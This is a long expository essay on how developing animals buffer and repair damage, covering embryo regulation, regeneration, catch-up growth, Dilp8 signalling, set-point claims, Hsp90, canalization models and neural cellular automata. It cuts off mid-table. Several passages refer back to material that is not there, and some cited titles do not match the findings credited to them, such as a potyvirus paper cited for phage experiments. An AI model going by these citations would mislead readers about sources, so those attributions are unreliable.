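Animals recover from losses during development in three main ways. In regulation, an early embryo whose cells have died or moved still forms a whole body. In regeneration, an animal regrows a part that had already formed. In catch-up growth, a body or organ that has fallen behind in size grows unusually fast. H'ng, Amarasinghe and colleagues (2024), in *Compensatory growth and recovery of cartilage cytoarchitecture after transient cell death*, point out that regeneration replaces tissue that once existed, while catch-up growth has to supply tissue that would have existed if nothing had disturbed growth.

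A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a chosen value and switches the heating on or off. Repair in a body might likewise involve a sensor, a standard and a response. Biologists have identified many of the responses and some of the sensors, but it is often unclear whether a developing body compares anything with a standard.

### Whole embryos from half the cells

In 1888 the German anatomist Wilhelm Roux used a hot needle to kill one cell in two-cell frog embryos. The surviving cell typically formed half an embryo, and Roux concluded that each cell develops its own part of the body largely independently. Three years later, Hans Driesch shook two-cell sea urchin embryos until the cells separated. He expected half-larvae, and each cell did at first divide like half an embryo, producing an open half-sphere. But the half-spheres closed up, and many became small, complete larvae.

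The results differed mainly because Roux had left the dead cell in place. In 1910 J. F. McClendon sucked one cell out of two-celled frog embryos, and the remaining cell could then form a whole embryo. Contact with the dead cell had apparently caused Roux's surviving cells to develop as half-embryos.

Regulation works only if each fragment has the right materials. When Hans Spemann divided newt embryos with a loop of hair, a half that lacked a certain region of the egg formed only a lump of belly tissue. Regulation also depends on timing. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, notes in *Bioelectric networks* (2023) that human embryos that split early become identical twins. Splits later than about two weeks after fertilization tend to produce conjoined twins.

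Driesch came to believe that no machine could be cut in half and still work as a whole, so he attributed development to a non-physical agency. Inhibition between cells offers a physical explanation. In the quail embryos described earlier, a cut frees each half from the tension that would have prevented a second body axis from forming. The cells respond to the loss of this inhibition, so nothing has to count them or compare the embryo with a plan. It is harder to explain how a half-sized embryo scales down its whole pattern.

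Some arrangements of cells limit the harm from cell death without any repair. In *Stereotyped Subclones Revealed by High‐Density Single‐Cell Lineage Tracing Support Robust Development*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) grew human stem cells into early lung cells over ten days and reconstructed the cells' family tree from edits to a DNA barcode. Many branches of the tree contained the same cell types in similar proportions.

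They then simulated a tissue of 1,024 cells that combine into 128 working units, each with eight cells of four types, and let cells die at random. More units survived when every branch of eight cells contained the full set for one unit than when the types were scattered at random. With full sets, losing a branch of eight eliminates exactly one unit. With scattered types, the lost branch might contain three cells of a type that each unit needs one of, which would leave three units incomplete. Zhang and colleagues did not test this by killing cells in the dish, and the simulation assumes surviving cells can move to wherever a unit needs them.

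### Regrowing a lost part

Regeneration begins with signs of damage. *Buffering of genetic defects in animal development by regeneration programs* (Ando, Bangru and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including low oxygen, mechanical strain, signals from immune cells, and hydrogen peroxide, which builds up within minutes of a wound. These cues activate stretches of regulatory DNA, which switch on genes for regrowth.

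To replace a lost part, a body needs more information than the damage itself provides. A salamander regrows only a hand if its arm is cut at the wrist, but a whole arm if it is cut at the shoulder. One explanation is that cells keep a record of their position along the limb, and that new tissue grows wherever cells from distant positions touch, until it fills in the positions between them.

Around 1970 Horst Bohn showed that this rule can lengthen a cockroach's leg that is already too long. Suppose the positions along the shin are numbered from 1 to 10. If a stump with positions 1 and 2 receives a graft with positions 8 to 10, the missing middle grows and the leg approaches its normal length. If a stump with positions 1 to 8 receives a graft with positions 2 to 10, the leg starts out too long. But because positions 8 and 2 now touch, the positions between them grow in reverse order and make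 the leg even longer. The cells evidently respond to differences from their neighbours rather than to the length of the whole leg.

Ando and colleagues found that regeneration genes can also respond to inherited defects. They were screening zebrafish larvae for mutations that interfere with regeneration when they found one that switched on a regeneration gene in uninjured fish. The mutation was in *fras1*, a gene that helps to hold skin together. In people, mutations in this gene cause Fraser syndrome, whose features include blistered skin and fused fingers. The regeneration gene was active where the mutant larvae's fins were breaking down. Ando and colleagues then disrupted 15 genes linked to human birth disorders. About half of the disruptions significantly increased the number of larvae that had both a visible defect and an active regeneration gene.

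To test whether the response protects the fish, researchers partly blocked Fgf, a growth signal that regeneration requires. The fins of *fras1* mutants then degenerated more severely. This suggests that the response does protect them, but the block also stunted normal fish, so some of the extra damage may have come from its general harm. Any protection is limited, since most of the mutants die within about two weeks. It is also unknown what detects the weakness in the tissue.

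### How a damaged organ delays adulthood

A fly's wings, legs and eyes grow inside the larva as small pouches of tissue called imaginal discs. The larva has to repair a damaged disc before maturing, because its capacity to regenerate declines afterwards. According to *Growth and Maturation in Development*, the discovery that larvae with damaged discs postpone metamorphosis dates back to the 1970s.

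The delay depends on a hormone called Dilp8. *Drosophila Trus, the orthologue of mammalian PDCD2L* describes the sequence. Impaired growth activates a stress protein in the disc, and the disc releases Dilp8. Dilp8 acts on brain neurons that have the receptor Lgr3. This reduces the release of a second hormone and so blocks production of ecdysone, the moulting hormone. The larva does not form a pupa until ecdysone rises.

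In *Dilp8 requires the neuronal relaxin receptor Lgr3*, Garelli, Heredia and colleagues (2015) damaged wing discs by switching on a gene that kills cells. The larvae formed pupae a median of 72 hours late, but without working Lgr3 the delay was 50 hours shorter. Flies that lacked Lgr3 had less symmetrical wings even when uninjured. Their index of asymmetry, a variance, was about three times the normal value, so the typical difference between left and right was about 1.7 times as large.

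The delay does not always help the fly. *A Set of Novel Venom Proteins* describes a parasitic wasp that delays its host's development by causing cell death in the discs, which raises Dilp8 production. *Drosophila storage proteins promote both the rate and the duration* describes a type of tumour that halts development at the end of the larval stage through the same hormone. The hormone signals that something is wrong with a disc, but it apparently carries no information about what the disc should look like.

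Dilp8 also acts in uninjured flies. Blanco-Obregon, El Marzkioui and colleagues (2022), in *A Dilp8-dependent time window ensures tissue size adjustment in Drosophila*, asked whether wings correct their size continuously or only at a particular time. They compared left and right wing discs and found large size differences in growing larvae. By seven hours after the pupa formed, the asymmetry index had fallen by 87%. Without Dilp8, the differences remained large.

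The hormone Dilp8 came from the larva's skin, in a burst that subsided within two hours. Blocking its production only in the wing discs did not make the wings less symmetrical. So in normal growth, Dilp8 seems to start a short period of correction rather than signal a wing's size, and nobody knows what the wings sense during that period.

In *The Hippo signalling pathway coordinates organ growth and limits developmental variability*, Boone, Colombani and colleagues (2016) had proposed a more direct feedback loop in which Hippo, a pathway that reflects an organ's growth, controls the *dilp8* gene. Altering the stretch of DNA through which Hippo acts on the gene made flies more asymmetrical, much as losing the gene does. But Blanco-Obregon and colleagues found that the burst from the skin does not need Hippo, so the two results are not yet reconciled.

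### How completely growth catches up

Doctors first described catch-up growth in 1963, in children treated for conditions such as coeliac disease. According to *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?*, a study of catch-up growth should show that something slowed a child's growth, that the cause ended or the body compensated for it, and that the child then grew faster than normal. Many studies instead count a child as caught up after passing a fixed cut-off, such as the third percentile of height for age. A child can do that without returning to the earlier growth curve, so reported rates of catch-up are hard to compare. *Inadequate linear catch-up growth in children born small for gestational age* reviews cases in which children remain short.

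Mice can recover almost completely from a brief shortage of food. In *Nutrient-regulated dynamics of chondroprogenitors in the postnatal murine growth plate*, researchers halved the diet of 27-day-old mice for a week. By the end of the week, their shinbones were shorter than those of well-fed mice, by 0.64 mm in males and 0.75 mm in females. Four weeks later, the gaps had shrunk to 0.02 mm and 0.10 mm.

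This recovery may not require a target. Long bones lengthen at growth plates, discs of cartilage near their ends. *Gut microbiota in regulation of childhood bone growth* explains that the cells there seem to have limited growth potential, which they use up as the bone lengthens. Undernutrition slows growth, which leaves more of that potential for later.

Suppose a bone can still grow 10 mm and adds a fifth of its remaining growth each week. In the first week, a well-fed animal's bone adds 2 mm, while a starved animal's adds nothing. In the second week, the starved animal eats normally and its bone adds 2 mm, while the other's adds 1.6 mm. After ten weeks of normal feeding, the gap has shrunk from 2 mm to about 0.2 mm, although neither body has measured the bone's length. If the body instead compared the bone's length with a target and made up a fifth of the difference each week, the bone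 would grow in exactly the same way. Growth curves alone therefore cannot show whether a bone is growing toward a target length or using up a limited capacity for growth.

Damaging one limb is a better test. Roselló-Díez, Madisen and colleagues (2018) stopped roughly half the cartilage cells in the left hind limbs of mouse fetuses from dividing (*Cell-nonautonomous local and systemic responses to cell arrest*). The bones in both hind limbs were about 10% shorter than in normal fetuses, so the left and right still matched.

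Two responses kept the limbs equal. First, unaffected cells in the damaged cartilage divided more often. This also happened in bones kept alive outside the body, so it did not require signals from the rest of the animal. The extra division occurred where cartilage cells were less dense than usual, so the cells may sense density. Second, the rest of the body, including the right limb, grew less, apparently because the placenta worked less well. *A JAK/STAT-Pdk1-S6K axis bypasses systemic growth restrictions to promote regeneration* reports a similar general slowdown in fly larvae with damaged tissue.

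H'ng and colleagues killed cartilage cells in the left limb instead. If catch-up growth came only from growth potential that resting cells had saved, killing cells should have prevented it. But the cartilage regained an almost normal structure within about a week of birth. Around birth, the left thighbone was on average 77% as long as the right. It reached 91% within three days and stayed between 90 and 95% until day 100, when growth had already ended.

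Much of that improvement occurs because a fixed gap is a smaller share of a longer bone. In millimetres, the gap did not shrink during the first two weeks, and by day 100 it had widened. The injured limb recovered much of its ability to grow but never made up the lost length. This is evidence against saved potential as the whole explanation, and also against the idea that the limb reliably reaches a target length.

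### Displaced faces and the set-point claim

Levin argues that tissues do pursue a target. In his 2018 talk *What Bodies Think About*, he proposes that they store an anatomical set point, a pattern that cells compare with the body's current shape. The cells act to reduce the difference and stop when the shape is right. He contrasts this with the view that genes produce proteins, proteins interact, and a body emerges without any check on the result.

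One of his main examples is the face of the frog *Xenopus*. Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin deformed one side of tadpoles' faces by injecting RNA into one cell of two-celled embryos, then tracked 32 points on the tadpoles' heads. According to *Study shows developing organisms can identify and fix abnormalities* (2012), a summary from Tufts University, jaws and gill arches shifted towards their usual positions before the tadpoles became frogs. Eyes and noses recovered less consistently. In severely deformed tadpoles, organs moved much further than in normal growth, so they cannot simply have been following a fixed set of movements. The researchers suggested that each organ determines its distance and angle from a reference point, such as the brain, by exchanging signals with it.

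In later experiments, recovery depended on the cause of the defect. Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, deformed tadpoles' faces in four ways. Among tadpoles exposed to the drug thioridazine, the share with severe cartilage defects fell from over 60% to 13%. Among those exposed to another drug, ICI 118,551, it stayed between 90 and 98%. Tadpoles could reshape cartilage but apparently could not make pieces that had never formed. Some tadpoles with two misshapen eyes corrected only one of them.

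In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) found that defects caused by the drug ivermectin persisted or worsened. Even among tadpoles that recovered from thioridazine, some muscles returned to normal while the cartilage beside them did not. If tadpoles corrected the whole face toward a single target, we would expect more uniform correction, though a drug may also damage whatever does the correcting. Jones and colleagues write that it is still unclear how tadpoles detect a defect.

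A more cautious reading is that many local processes each keep one relationship roughly constant, such as the density of cells or the tension between a muscle and a cartilage. Together, these processes could produce a normal face without any description of one. Pinet and colleagues found that untreated tadpoles also became more alike over the same period, so the correction may be part of ordinary growth.

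Levin's other examples show that some outcomes stay constant while the steps change. Newts with abnormally large cells build kidney tubules of the usual size from fewer cells, and if the cells are enormous, a single one bends round to form the tube. This is good evidence that the tube's size is controlled, but the control could work like a thermostat, regulating only one quantity. A salamander's tail grafted onto the animal's side gradually turns into a limb, which is harder to explain by local control. Signals from the surrounding flank might explain it, but they would have to reorganize the whole graft. There is good evidence for feedback on particular quantities, but not yet for a stored plan of the whole anatomy.

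### Worms that regrow two heads

The best evidence that tissues store a pattern of some kind comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. Levin's group cut planarians and briefly used a drug to disturb the electrical differences between their cells. The fragments grew a head at each end. Weeks later, the researchers cut off both heads in plain water, and the trunk again grew two. The worms' DNA sequence had not changed. When the researchers forced the electrical state back to normal, later fragments grew a single head again. The altered state could also persist in a normal-looking worm with one head and show only after the worm was cut.

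Something other than the DNA sequence must therefore preserve the difference, but it need not store a plan of the whole body. Whether a planarian's wound grows a head or a tail depends largely on the activity of a signalling pathway called Wnt, and blocking this pathway also produces two-headed worms. If a disturbance makes the two ends of a trunk alike, both wounds may start a head, and the new heads may then maintain the conditions for growing two more. One-headed and two-headed worms would then be alternative attractors, like the two stable states of a genetic switch, and a single bit could record which state a worm is in.

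Whichever account is right, regeneration restores the pattern the tissue currently holds, even if that pattern is abnormal. A two-headed worm regrows its extra head after it is cut off, through the same process that would heal an ordinary worm.

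## Whether robustness was selected for or comes with the system

Waddington assumed that natural selection had produced the buffering he saw in development. This is plausible for disturbances that embryos often meet, such as changes in temperature, because an animal that develops normally in both warm and cool conditions will tend to leave more offspring. It is less plausible for mutations, because few animals carry a new harmful mutation in any particular gene. *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness* (de Visser, Hermisson and colleagues, 2003) compares biologists' three main explanations for robustness to mutation.

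Under the adaptive hypothesis, selection favoured certain gene variants because they hide the effects of mutations. If so, robustness should be greatest where mutations are frequent and in traits whose best value has long stayed the same.

The congruence hypothesis holds that selection favoured buffering against environmental variation and developmental noise, and that the same mechanisms buffer against mutations as a side effect. If so, losing a gene that Supports one kind of robustness should usually weaken the other too.

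According to the intrinsic hypothesis, robustness to mutation follows from how enzymes and gene networks work, or from what they need to work at all. If so, robustness should appear even where selection could not have favoured it. More than one of these hypotheses can be true of the same trait.

### Why direct selection is weak

Suppose a gene mutates to a harmful form in a fraction u of offspring, and that carriers leave fewer offspring than others by a fraction s. Selection removes the mutants as new ones arise, so their frequency settles at about u/s. The average loss to the population is then

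(u/s) × s = u.

If the mutation rate u is one in 100,000, a mutation that reduces its carriers' offspring by 10% settles at a frequency of one in 10,000. A mutation that reduces them by 1% settles at one in 1,000. Either way, the population loses one offspring in 100,000, which is the most that a variant hiding the mutation completely could save. Selection for buffering is therefore hardly stronger in vital traits than in minor ones.

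Chance tends to outweigh such a small advantage in populations of fewer than about 1/u individuals, or 100,000 in this example. So does any side effect of the buffer that reduces offspring by more than one in 100,000. A buffer can also do harm while a trait is still evolving towards a new best value, because it may hide helpful mutations along with harmful ones.

The argument is much weaker against a mechanism that buffers many genes at once. A mechanism that hides the effects of mutations in 1,000 genes could have an advantage of up to 1%, which is easily enough for selection to act on. Chaperones, proteins that help other proteins fold, are the obvious candidates.

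### The dispute over dominance

Biologists first argued about these explanations in the 1920s and 1930s, over a simpler kind of robustness. Many harmful mutations are recessive, which means one mutant copy of a gene has little effect if the other copy is normal. The normal copy is then called dominant.

Ronald Fisher proposed in 1928 that selection had produced this dominance. He thought that mutations originally had visible effects in carriers of a single copy, and that variants of other genes, called modifiers, gradually evolved to hide those effects. Sewall Wright, who had studied the guinea pigs with extra toes, replied that selection on such modifiers would be weak, only about as strong as the mutation rate. He argued instead that dominance comes from the chemistry of enzymes. The output of a chain of reactions levels off as the activity of any one enzyme rises. The usual amount of enzyme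 is on the flat part of this curve, as with the face's response to *Fgf8*, so an organism with half that amount makes nearly as much of the product. J. B. S. Haldane suggested that selection favoured a surplus of enzyme for difficult conditions, so one working copy of the gene is enough in ordinary ones. Fisher's view corresponds to the adaptive hypothesis, Wright's to the intrinsic one and Haldane's to congruence.

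In 1981 Henrik Kacser and James Burns gave Wright's view a mathematical basis. In a simple version of their model, the output of a chain of n enzymes with activities e₁ to eₙ is

J = C/(1/e₁ + 1/e₂ + … + 1/eₙ),

where C is a constant. With ten enzymes that each have an activity of 1, the sum in the denominator is 10. Halving one enzyme's activity raises the sum to 11, so output falls by only 9%. Removing that enzyme altogether stops production. A mutation that destroys the enzyme is therefore largely recessive, though nothing has evolved to protect its carriers.

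For mild mutations, however, the model predicts that neither version of the gene is dominant. If two mutant copies lower an enzyme's activity by only 2%, output falls by about 0.2%, and with one mutant copy it falls by about 0.1%. *The Debate over Dominance* reports that real mutations follow this pattern, with severe ones more recessive than mild ones. Fisher's theory does not predict this, because selection on a modifier does not depend on how harmful the mutation is. The same source describes a more direct test, H. Allen Orr's 1991 study of the alga *Chlamydomonas*. The alga's cells normally have one copy of each gene, so dominance modifiers have had no opportunity to evolve. Yet when researchers construct cells with two copies, mutations tend to be recessive in them too.

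Wright's explanation therefore fits most of the evidence, though dominance may not be as inevitable as Kacser and Burns thought. In some models of pathways that can oscillate, halving one enzyme changes the output considerably. Fisher's modifiers also exist, in plants of the cabbage family that reject their own pollen. *Evolution of self‐incompatibility in the Brassicaceae* describes them as the first empirical evidence for his idea. Plants with two different versions of the genes for recognizing pollen are common, so a modifier that affects which version is dominant can act in many plants. This exception supports the argument about mutation rates, since direct selection seems to have succeeded where the genetic differences were frequent.

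### Networks that only have to settle

Wright's argument concerned single enzymes. Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington’s canalization revisited*, looked for something similar in whole gene networks. They simulated populations of 500 individuals, each with a network of ten genes. An individual's genotype was a table of numbers, in which wᵢⱼ gave the effect of gene j's product on gene i. Expression levels ranged from −1 to 1 and changed according to the rule

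sᵢ(t + 1) = f(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)),

where f is a steep S-shaped curve, close to an on/off switch. Development consisted of repeating this update from a fixed starting state. If the levels settled within 100 steps, they became the individual's phenotype. If they did not settle, the individual died.

Survivors mated at random, and offspring inherited each row of the table from one parent or the other. About one offspring in ten also had a new mutation. To measure canalization, Siegal and Bergman changed one number in an individual's table and recorded how far its settled expression levels moved.

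They ran the simulation under four kinds of selection:

| Selection for the founder's expression pattern | Further conditions | Sensitivity to mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Network must settle | Fell |
| Weaker | Network must settle | Fell about as quickly |
| None | Network must settle | Fell |
| None | Network must settle, but each pair keeps trying until it has an offspring whose network does | Fell |

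The last condition removed the advantage of parents whose offspring were more often viable. In both runs without selection for a pattern, the expression patterns drifted well away from the founder's, so canalization cannot have evolved to protect an optimum.

In Siegal and Bergman's study, networks became robust to mutation through selection for a stable outcome of any kind, rather than a particular one. Individuals whose networks failed to settle were repeatedly lost, and denser networks responded more strongly to that loss. Networks with 75% of the possible connections had no advantage in robustness before they evolved, but they became the least sensitive to mutation. The share of mutations that left them able to settle rose from 73% to 95% over 400 generations. Siegal and Bergman concluded that canalization may be an inevitable consequence of complex development, but their results support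 a narrower claim, because selection was still necessary.

This probably also happens faster in the model than in nature. One simulated offspring in ten had a mutation in its ten genes, whereas in people a new mutation falls in the coding parts of any given ten genes about once in 2,000 births. But real populations hold many older variants, and mating may combine these in ways that fail, which would strengthen the selection somewhat.

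Siegal and Bergman concede that it is hard to think of a natural population in which development must be stable but its result does not matter, though they suggest that a species spreading into empty territory might come close. More importantly, they argue that selection for stability underlies selection for an optimum, so a canalized trait is no evidence that selection favoured buffering for its own sake. The kind of robustness that evolves also depends on what development has to achieve. *Gene network robustness as a multivariate character* (Le Rouzic, 2022) cites simulations by Odorico and colleagues in which networks had to maintain a stable state but did not have to converge on it from a different starting state. These networks became robust to mutation but sensitive to the environment.

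### Whether the same mechanisms buffer both

The case for congruence starts from how common environmental disturbances are. De Visser and colleagues cite estimates that one generation of new mutations adds only 0.1 to 1% as much variance to a trait as the environment does. A mechanism that buffers a trait against both could therefore evolve because of the environment alone.

This appears to happen in some simple systems. In simulations by Lauren Ancel and Walter Fontana, RNA molecules that kept their shape despite thermal fluctuations also kept it better when they mutated. *Adaptation of turnip mosaic potyvirus to a specific niche* describes an experiment in which researchers evolved Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, under fluctuating temperatures. The more heat-tolerant viruses that resulted also suffered less from random mutations. *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic,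 and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* used data on the deletion of nearly every non-essential yeast gene. Deletions that weakened robustness to one kind of disturbance generally weakened it to the others.

An average across many genes can still hide exceptions. *Network Hubs Buffer Environmental Variation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (Levy and Siegal, 2008) examined 4,718 yeast strains that each lacked one gene, and estimated that more than 300 of the missing genes normally keep genetically identical cells alike. Deleting *HTZ1*, a gene for a protein that helps to package DNA, had one of the strongest effects. *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness* (Richardson, Uppendahl and colleagues, 2013) then tested whether *HTZ1* also buffers mutations.

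Richardson and colleagues deleted *HTZ1* in a copy of each of 79 yeast lines descended from one ancestor, then compared 33 composite measures of cell shape with and without the gene. For about 2,000 generations, researchers had repeatedly restarted each line from a single individual, which left selection little chance to remove harmful mutations. Without *HTZ1*, cells of the same line varied more on all 33 measures, clearly so on 30. But the lines did not become more different from one another overall. Differences between lines changed significantly on nine measures, rising on four and falling on five. *HTZ1* therefore buffers noise but does not generally buffer mutations.

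Le Rouzic's simulations of gene networks suggest how both sets of findings can be true. Five measures of robustness to noise, mutation and instability were substantially correlated, but selection could still change them to different degrees. Congruence also seems to explain little about metabolism. *Environmental flexibility does not explain metabolic robustness* used models of the metabolism of several hundred bacterial strains and found that the ability to grow on many different nutrients does not explain how well bacteria withstand the loss of genes.

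### Hsp90 and hidden variation

Many biologists have considered Hsp90, a chaperone that supports many signalling proteins, the best candidate for a general buffer. In 1998 Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist reported that some fruit flies with one defective copy of the Hsp90 gene, or fed a drug that blocks the protein, developed abnormal eyes, wings, legs or other parts. The kind of abnormality depended on the strain. As with Waddington's crossveinless flies, breeding from the affected animals made an abnormality common, and it then appeared even in flies with normal Hsp90.

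Rutherford and Lindquist called Hsp90 a capacitor because it seemed to store genetic variation and release it under stress. Heat damages many proteins, which may occupy so much of the chaperone that too little remains for signalling. Some biologists proposed that selection had favoured Hsp90's buffering because a store of hidden variation helps a population adapt. Levy and Siegal report that this idea generally meets with scepticism, although a mathematical model shows that a variant controlling the release of hidden variation can spread under realistic conditions.

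Later work on flies found a more selective effect. *Control of Canalization and Evolvability by Hsp90* (Milton, Ulane and Rutherford, 2006) compared 450 males that had one defective copy of the Hsp90 gene with 450 matched brothers that had none, across nine genetic backgrounds. Of the males with the defective copy, 35 had an unusual number of certain large bristles, compared with 8 of their brothers. Traits that normally vary, such as wing size, were no more variable. Milton and colleagues doubt that Hsp90 evolved as a "canalization gene", since a gene with that function should not affect some traits so much more than others. They suggest that the affected traits have thresholds and that low Hsp90 brings some flies close to them, much as heating seems to have done in Waddington's experiment.

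A more basic objection is that exposing hidden variation does not prove a loss of robustness. Richardson and colleagues explain why with a gene that has two versions, X1 and X2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each version hides the effects of 60 possible mutations, and that 40 of these are hidden by both. Selection removes mutations with visible effects, so a population with X1 accumulates only the 60 that X1 hides. Replacing X1 with X2 then exposes 20 of them. Switching a population from X2 to X1 would also expose 20, so each version would look like a buffer even though the two are equally robust. The same objection applies to Waddington's heat treatment and any other disturbance that exposes variation in a population that selection has already filtered.

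A fair test needs mutations that selection has not filtered. *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* (Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) tested 94 yeast lines, bred in the same way as those in the *HTZ1* study, by partly blocking Hsp90 with a drug. If Hsp90 buffers new mutations, the lines should have become more different from one another. Of 29 composite measures of cell shape, none showed a significant increase in the differences between lines, and seven showed a decrease. Natural strains, which selection had filtered, tended to become more different under the same treatment in all four collections tested. Selection had never filtered the combinations of genes in 78 offspring of a cross between two distant strains, and these offspring tended to become more alike.

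Hsp90 therefore seems to strengthen the effects of new mutations slightly more often than it hides them. But blocking Hsp90 mostly changed which lines had the most extreme shapes, and the spread among them stayed much the same. Other studies had already found mutations that take effect only when Hsp90 is working, including some that help fungi or tumours resist drugs. The experiment measured the shape of single yeast cells, so Hsp90 might still buffer new mutations in animal development, but the flies' abnormalities are not good evidence that it does.

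### Patterns trained to grow, persist or regenerate

Neural cellular automata make it possible to do something like rerunning evolution with and without selection for robustness, which nobody can do with embryos. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020) introduced them as a toy model of development. Each automaton is a grid of cells, and each cell holds 16 numbers. Four of these determine the cell's colour and opacity, while the other 12 have no assigned meaning and can serve as signals. At each step, a cell updates its numbers based on its own state and the states of its eight neighbours. All cells use the same small neural network, with about 8,000 parameters, to compute these updates, much as the cells of a body share a genome. Each cell skips about half of the steps at random, so the cells don't all update in sync.

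In the first experiment, the researchers started from a single live cell, ran the automaton for 64 to 96 steps, and compared the result with a target image such as a lizard. They repeated this, adjusting the network's parameters each time to reduce the difference, until the automaton reliably grew the target. But when they let the trained patterns run for longer, many decayed or grew without stopping, and only some stayed nearly stable. During training, the researchers had checked the pattern only within that window of steps, and trained values could be affected by the same limitation.

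Next, they trained automata to keep the pattern. They stored 1,024 grids in a pool, ran a few at a time, and put the results back as future starting points. In each batch they also replaced the worst grid with a fresh single cell. The network had to maintain good patterns and repair the faulty ones it had produced earlier in training, which tended to make the target image an attractor. When the researchers erased half of a finished pattern or cut a square from its middle, some patterns partly grew back without having been trained to. The lizard recovered well, but others trained with the same settings reacted quite differently.

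In a third version, the researchers erased a random circle from three of the eight grids in each batch. These automata regenerated far better, even after rectangular cuts, which were not part of their training.

The first experiment counts against a strong form of the intrinsic hypothesis, since it shows that a system can reliably build an intricate pattern and still be unable to maintain it. In the second, as in Siegal and Bergman's simulations, selection for a stable outcome also produced some robustness that nobody had selected for. The third shows how effective direct selection can be when the disturbance is common. Damage affected three-eighths of the training examples, while a harmful mutation in a particular gene may affect only one birth in 100,000.

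The comparison with mutation is loose, however, because the researchers damaged the cells and left the shared network intact. They did alter the network once, when they rounded all the parameters to 8-bit values to make an online demonstration run faster. Training had not prepared the automata for this. Most still worked with only slight differences, but for a few the researchers had to choose the best of several saved versions. This is weak evidence that training for a stable pattern can also make automata somewhat tolerant of changes to the network.

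Noise during training may help too. According to Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’*, Sebastian Risi, Ben Hartl and Michael Levin gave an automaton a memory that could store the target image. Adding noise made training rely on the network instead of this memory, and the network could develop ways to resist disturbances and also learned new targets faster. In the same article, Ken Stanley cautions that evolution never had a target image to compare its results with, so lessons from these automata may not carry over to nature.

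In *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata*, Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues (2026) examined what attractors such training creates. They trained an automaton to grow a gecko that switches between green and blue whenever it receives a signal. They mapped each state of the whole grid to a point in two dimensions, and used a separate method to check for loops in the full data. After 2,000 rounds of training, the gecko could grow and turn from green to blue, but could not return to green. By 4,000 rounds, its states formed a closed loop between two attractors.

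When they then erased the middle of a blue gecko, it grew back whole but green. Their map suggests that the damage had pushed the grid into the green attractor's basin, where the automaton's ordinary dynamics turned the gecko green. This result comes from a single automaton, and the method gave much less clear results for individual cells and for more complicated patterns. If they had checked only the gecko's shape, they would have counted this as a complete recovery.

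## Differences between genetically identical animals

Animal development controls some features much more closely than others, just as the damaged gecko recovered its shape but not its colour. To find out which features vary by chance despite canalization, biologists raise genetically identical animals under the same conditions and record how they differ. Developmental noise can cause these differences, but so can small, unnoticed variations in genes or surroundings.

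### How a chance event becomes a lasting difference

Most random fluctuations in a cell soon fade as the cell makes and destroys molecules. A fluctuation has a later effect only if something preserves it. In a fruit fly's eye, each facet is either "pale" or "yellow", and the two types contain different light-sensitive pigments. A facet becomes yellow if a gene called *spineless* turns on in it and pale if it doesn't. Whether the gene turns on is random, so genetically identical flies have different arrangements of the two types.

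Feedback can enlarge a difference before fixing it. In the two-gene switch described earlier, suppose a cell starts with equal levels of A and B, exactly on the line between the two basins. If chance then gives A a slight excess δ over B, the excess at first grows according to

dδ/dt ≈ 0.11δ

for K = 0.4, with time measured in average lifetimes of a molecule. It doubles about every six lifetimes until the cell settles with A at 0.8 and B at 0.2. The same feedback that corrects small disturbances in a settled cell therefore magnifies them in an undecided one, and afterwards it protects the result.

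When cells inhibit the neighbours they touch, a cell's fate depends partly on which neighbours it happens to have. Chance differences in cell position can also be visible. Each marbled crayfish has its own pattern of pigment cells by the time it hatches. New pigment cells are added as the crayfish grows, but the pattern's main features persist for years.

### Comparing left with right

A fly's two wings have the same genes and nearly the same surroundings, so small random differences between them mostly reflect noise. Biologists call these differences fluctuating asymmetry. Klingenberg (2019), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, Developmental Instability, and Robustness*, uses the idea of a target phenotype, the one we would expect from a given genotype in a given environment. If T is the target size, c is noise that affects both wings, and r and l are noise in the right and left wing, then

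R − L = (T + c + r) − (T + c + l) = r − l.

Subtracting one wing's size from the other cancels the target size, which nobody can observe. It also cancels c, so a chance event that makes both wings equally too large doesn't affect the difference. Measurement error looks like asymmetry, so researchers measure each wing twice and subtract the variance between the repeats.

In *Genome-wide screen for deficiencies modifying Cyclin G-induced developmental instability in Drosophila melanogaster*, Ribeiro, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) searched for genes that affect this kind of noise. Normal flies are so symmetrical that changes are hard to detect, so they used flies that overproduce an altered form of Cyclin G, a protein that regulates growth and cell division. The index of wing-size asymmetry in these flies, which is a variance, is about 40 times normal, so the typical difference between left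 and right wings is about six times normal.

Ribeiro and colleagues crossed these flies with 495 stocks, each missing a different stretch of one chromosome, and could measure the wings for 452 of the combinations. In a first round of tests, 60 deletions seemed to change asymmetry. Only 29 did so again in a second round, 13 raising it and 16 lowering it. The researchers attribute many of the failures to repeat to variation in the comparison flies.

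They also tested all 60 deletions, plus eight that had shown no effect, in flies with normal Cyclin G. Sixty-five of the 68 had no detectable effect on asymmetry, and the other three raised it three- to fivefold. Normal wing growth can therefore tolerate losing one copy of many genes that matter when growth is already unstable, though samples of 30 flies would miss modest effects.

The genes responsible are harder to identify. Disrupting single genes in several growth-control pathways raised asymmetry in the Cyclin G flies, and so did disrupting any of five genes whose proteins bind directly to Cyclin G. But those five genes lie within deletions that lowered asymmetry, so other genes in the deleted stretches, alone or in combination, may explain the deletions' effects. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that symmetry probably depends on many processes rather than one master regulator.

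### Crayfish that share a genome

Marbled crayfish are all female and produce daughters from unfertilized eggs. Vogt and colleagues (2008), in *Production of different phenotypes from the same genotype*, raised several batches with the same food, always in excess. The sisters differed greatly in some traits and little in others:

| Trait | Differences among sisters |
|---|---|
| Shell length at a given juvenile stage | Typical deviation of about 4% |
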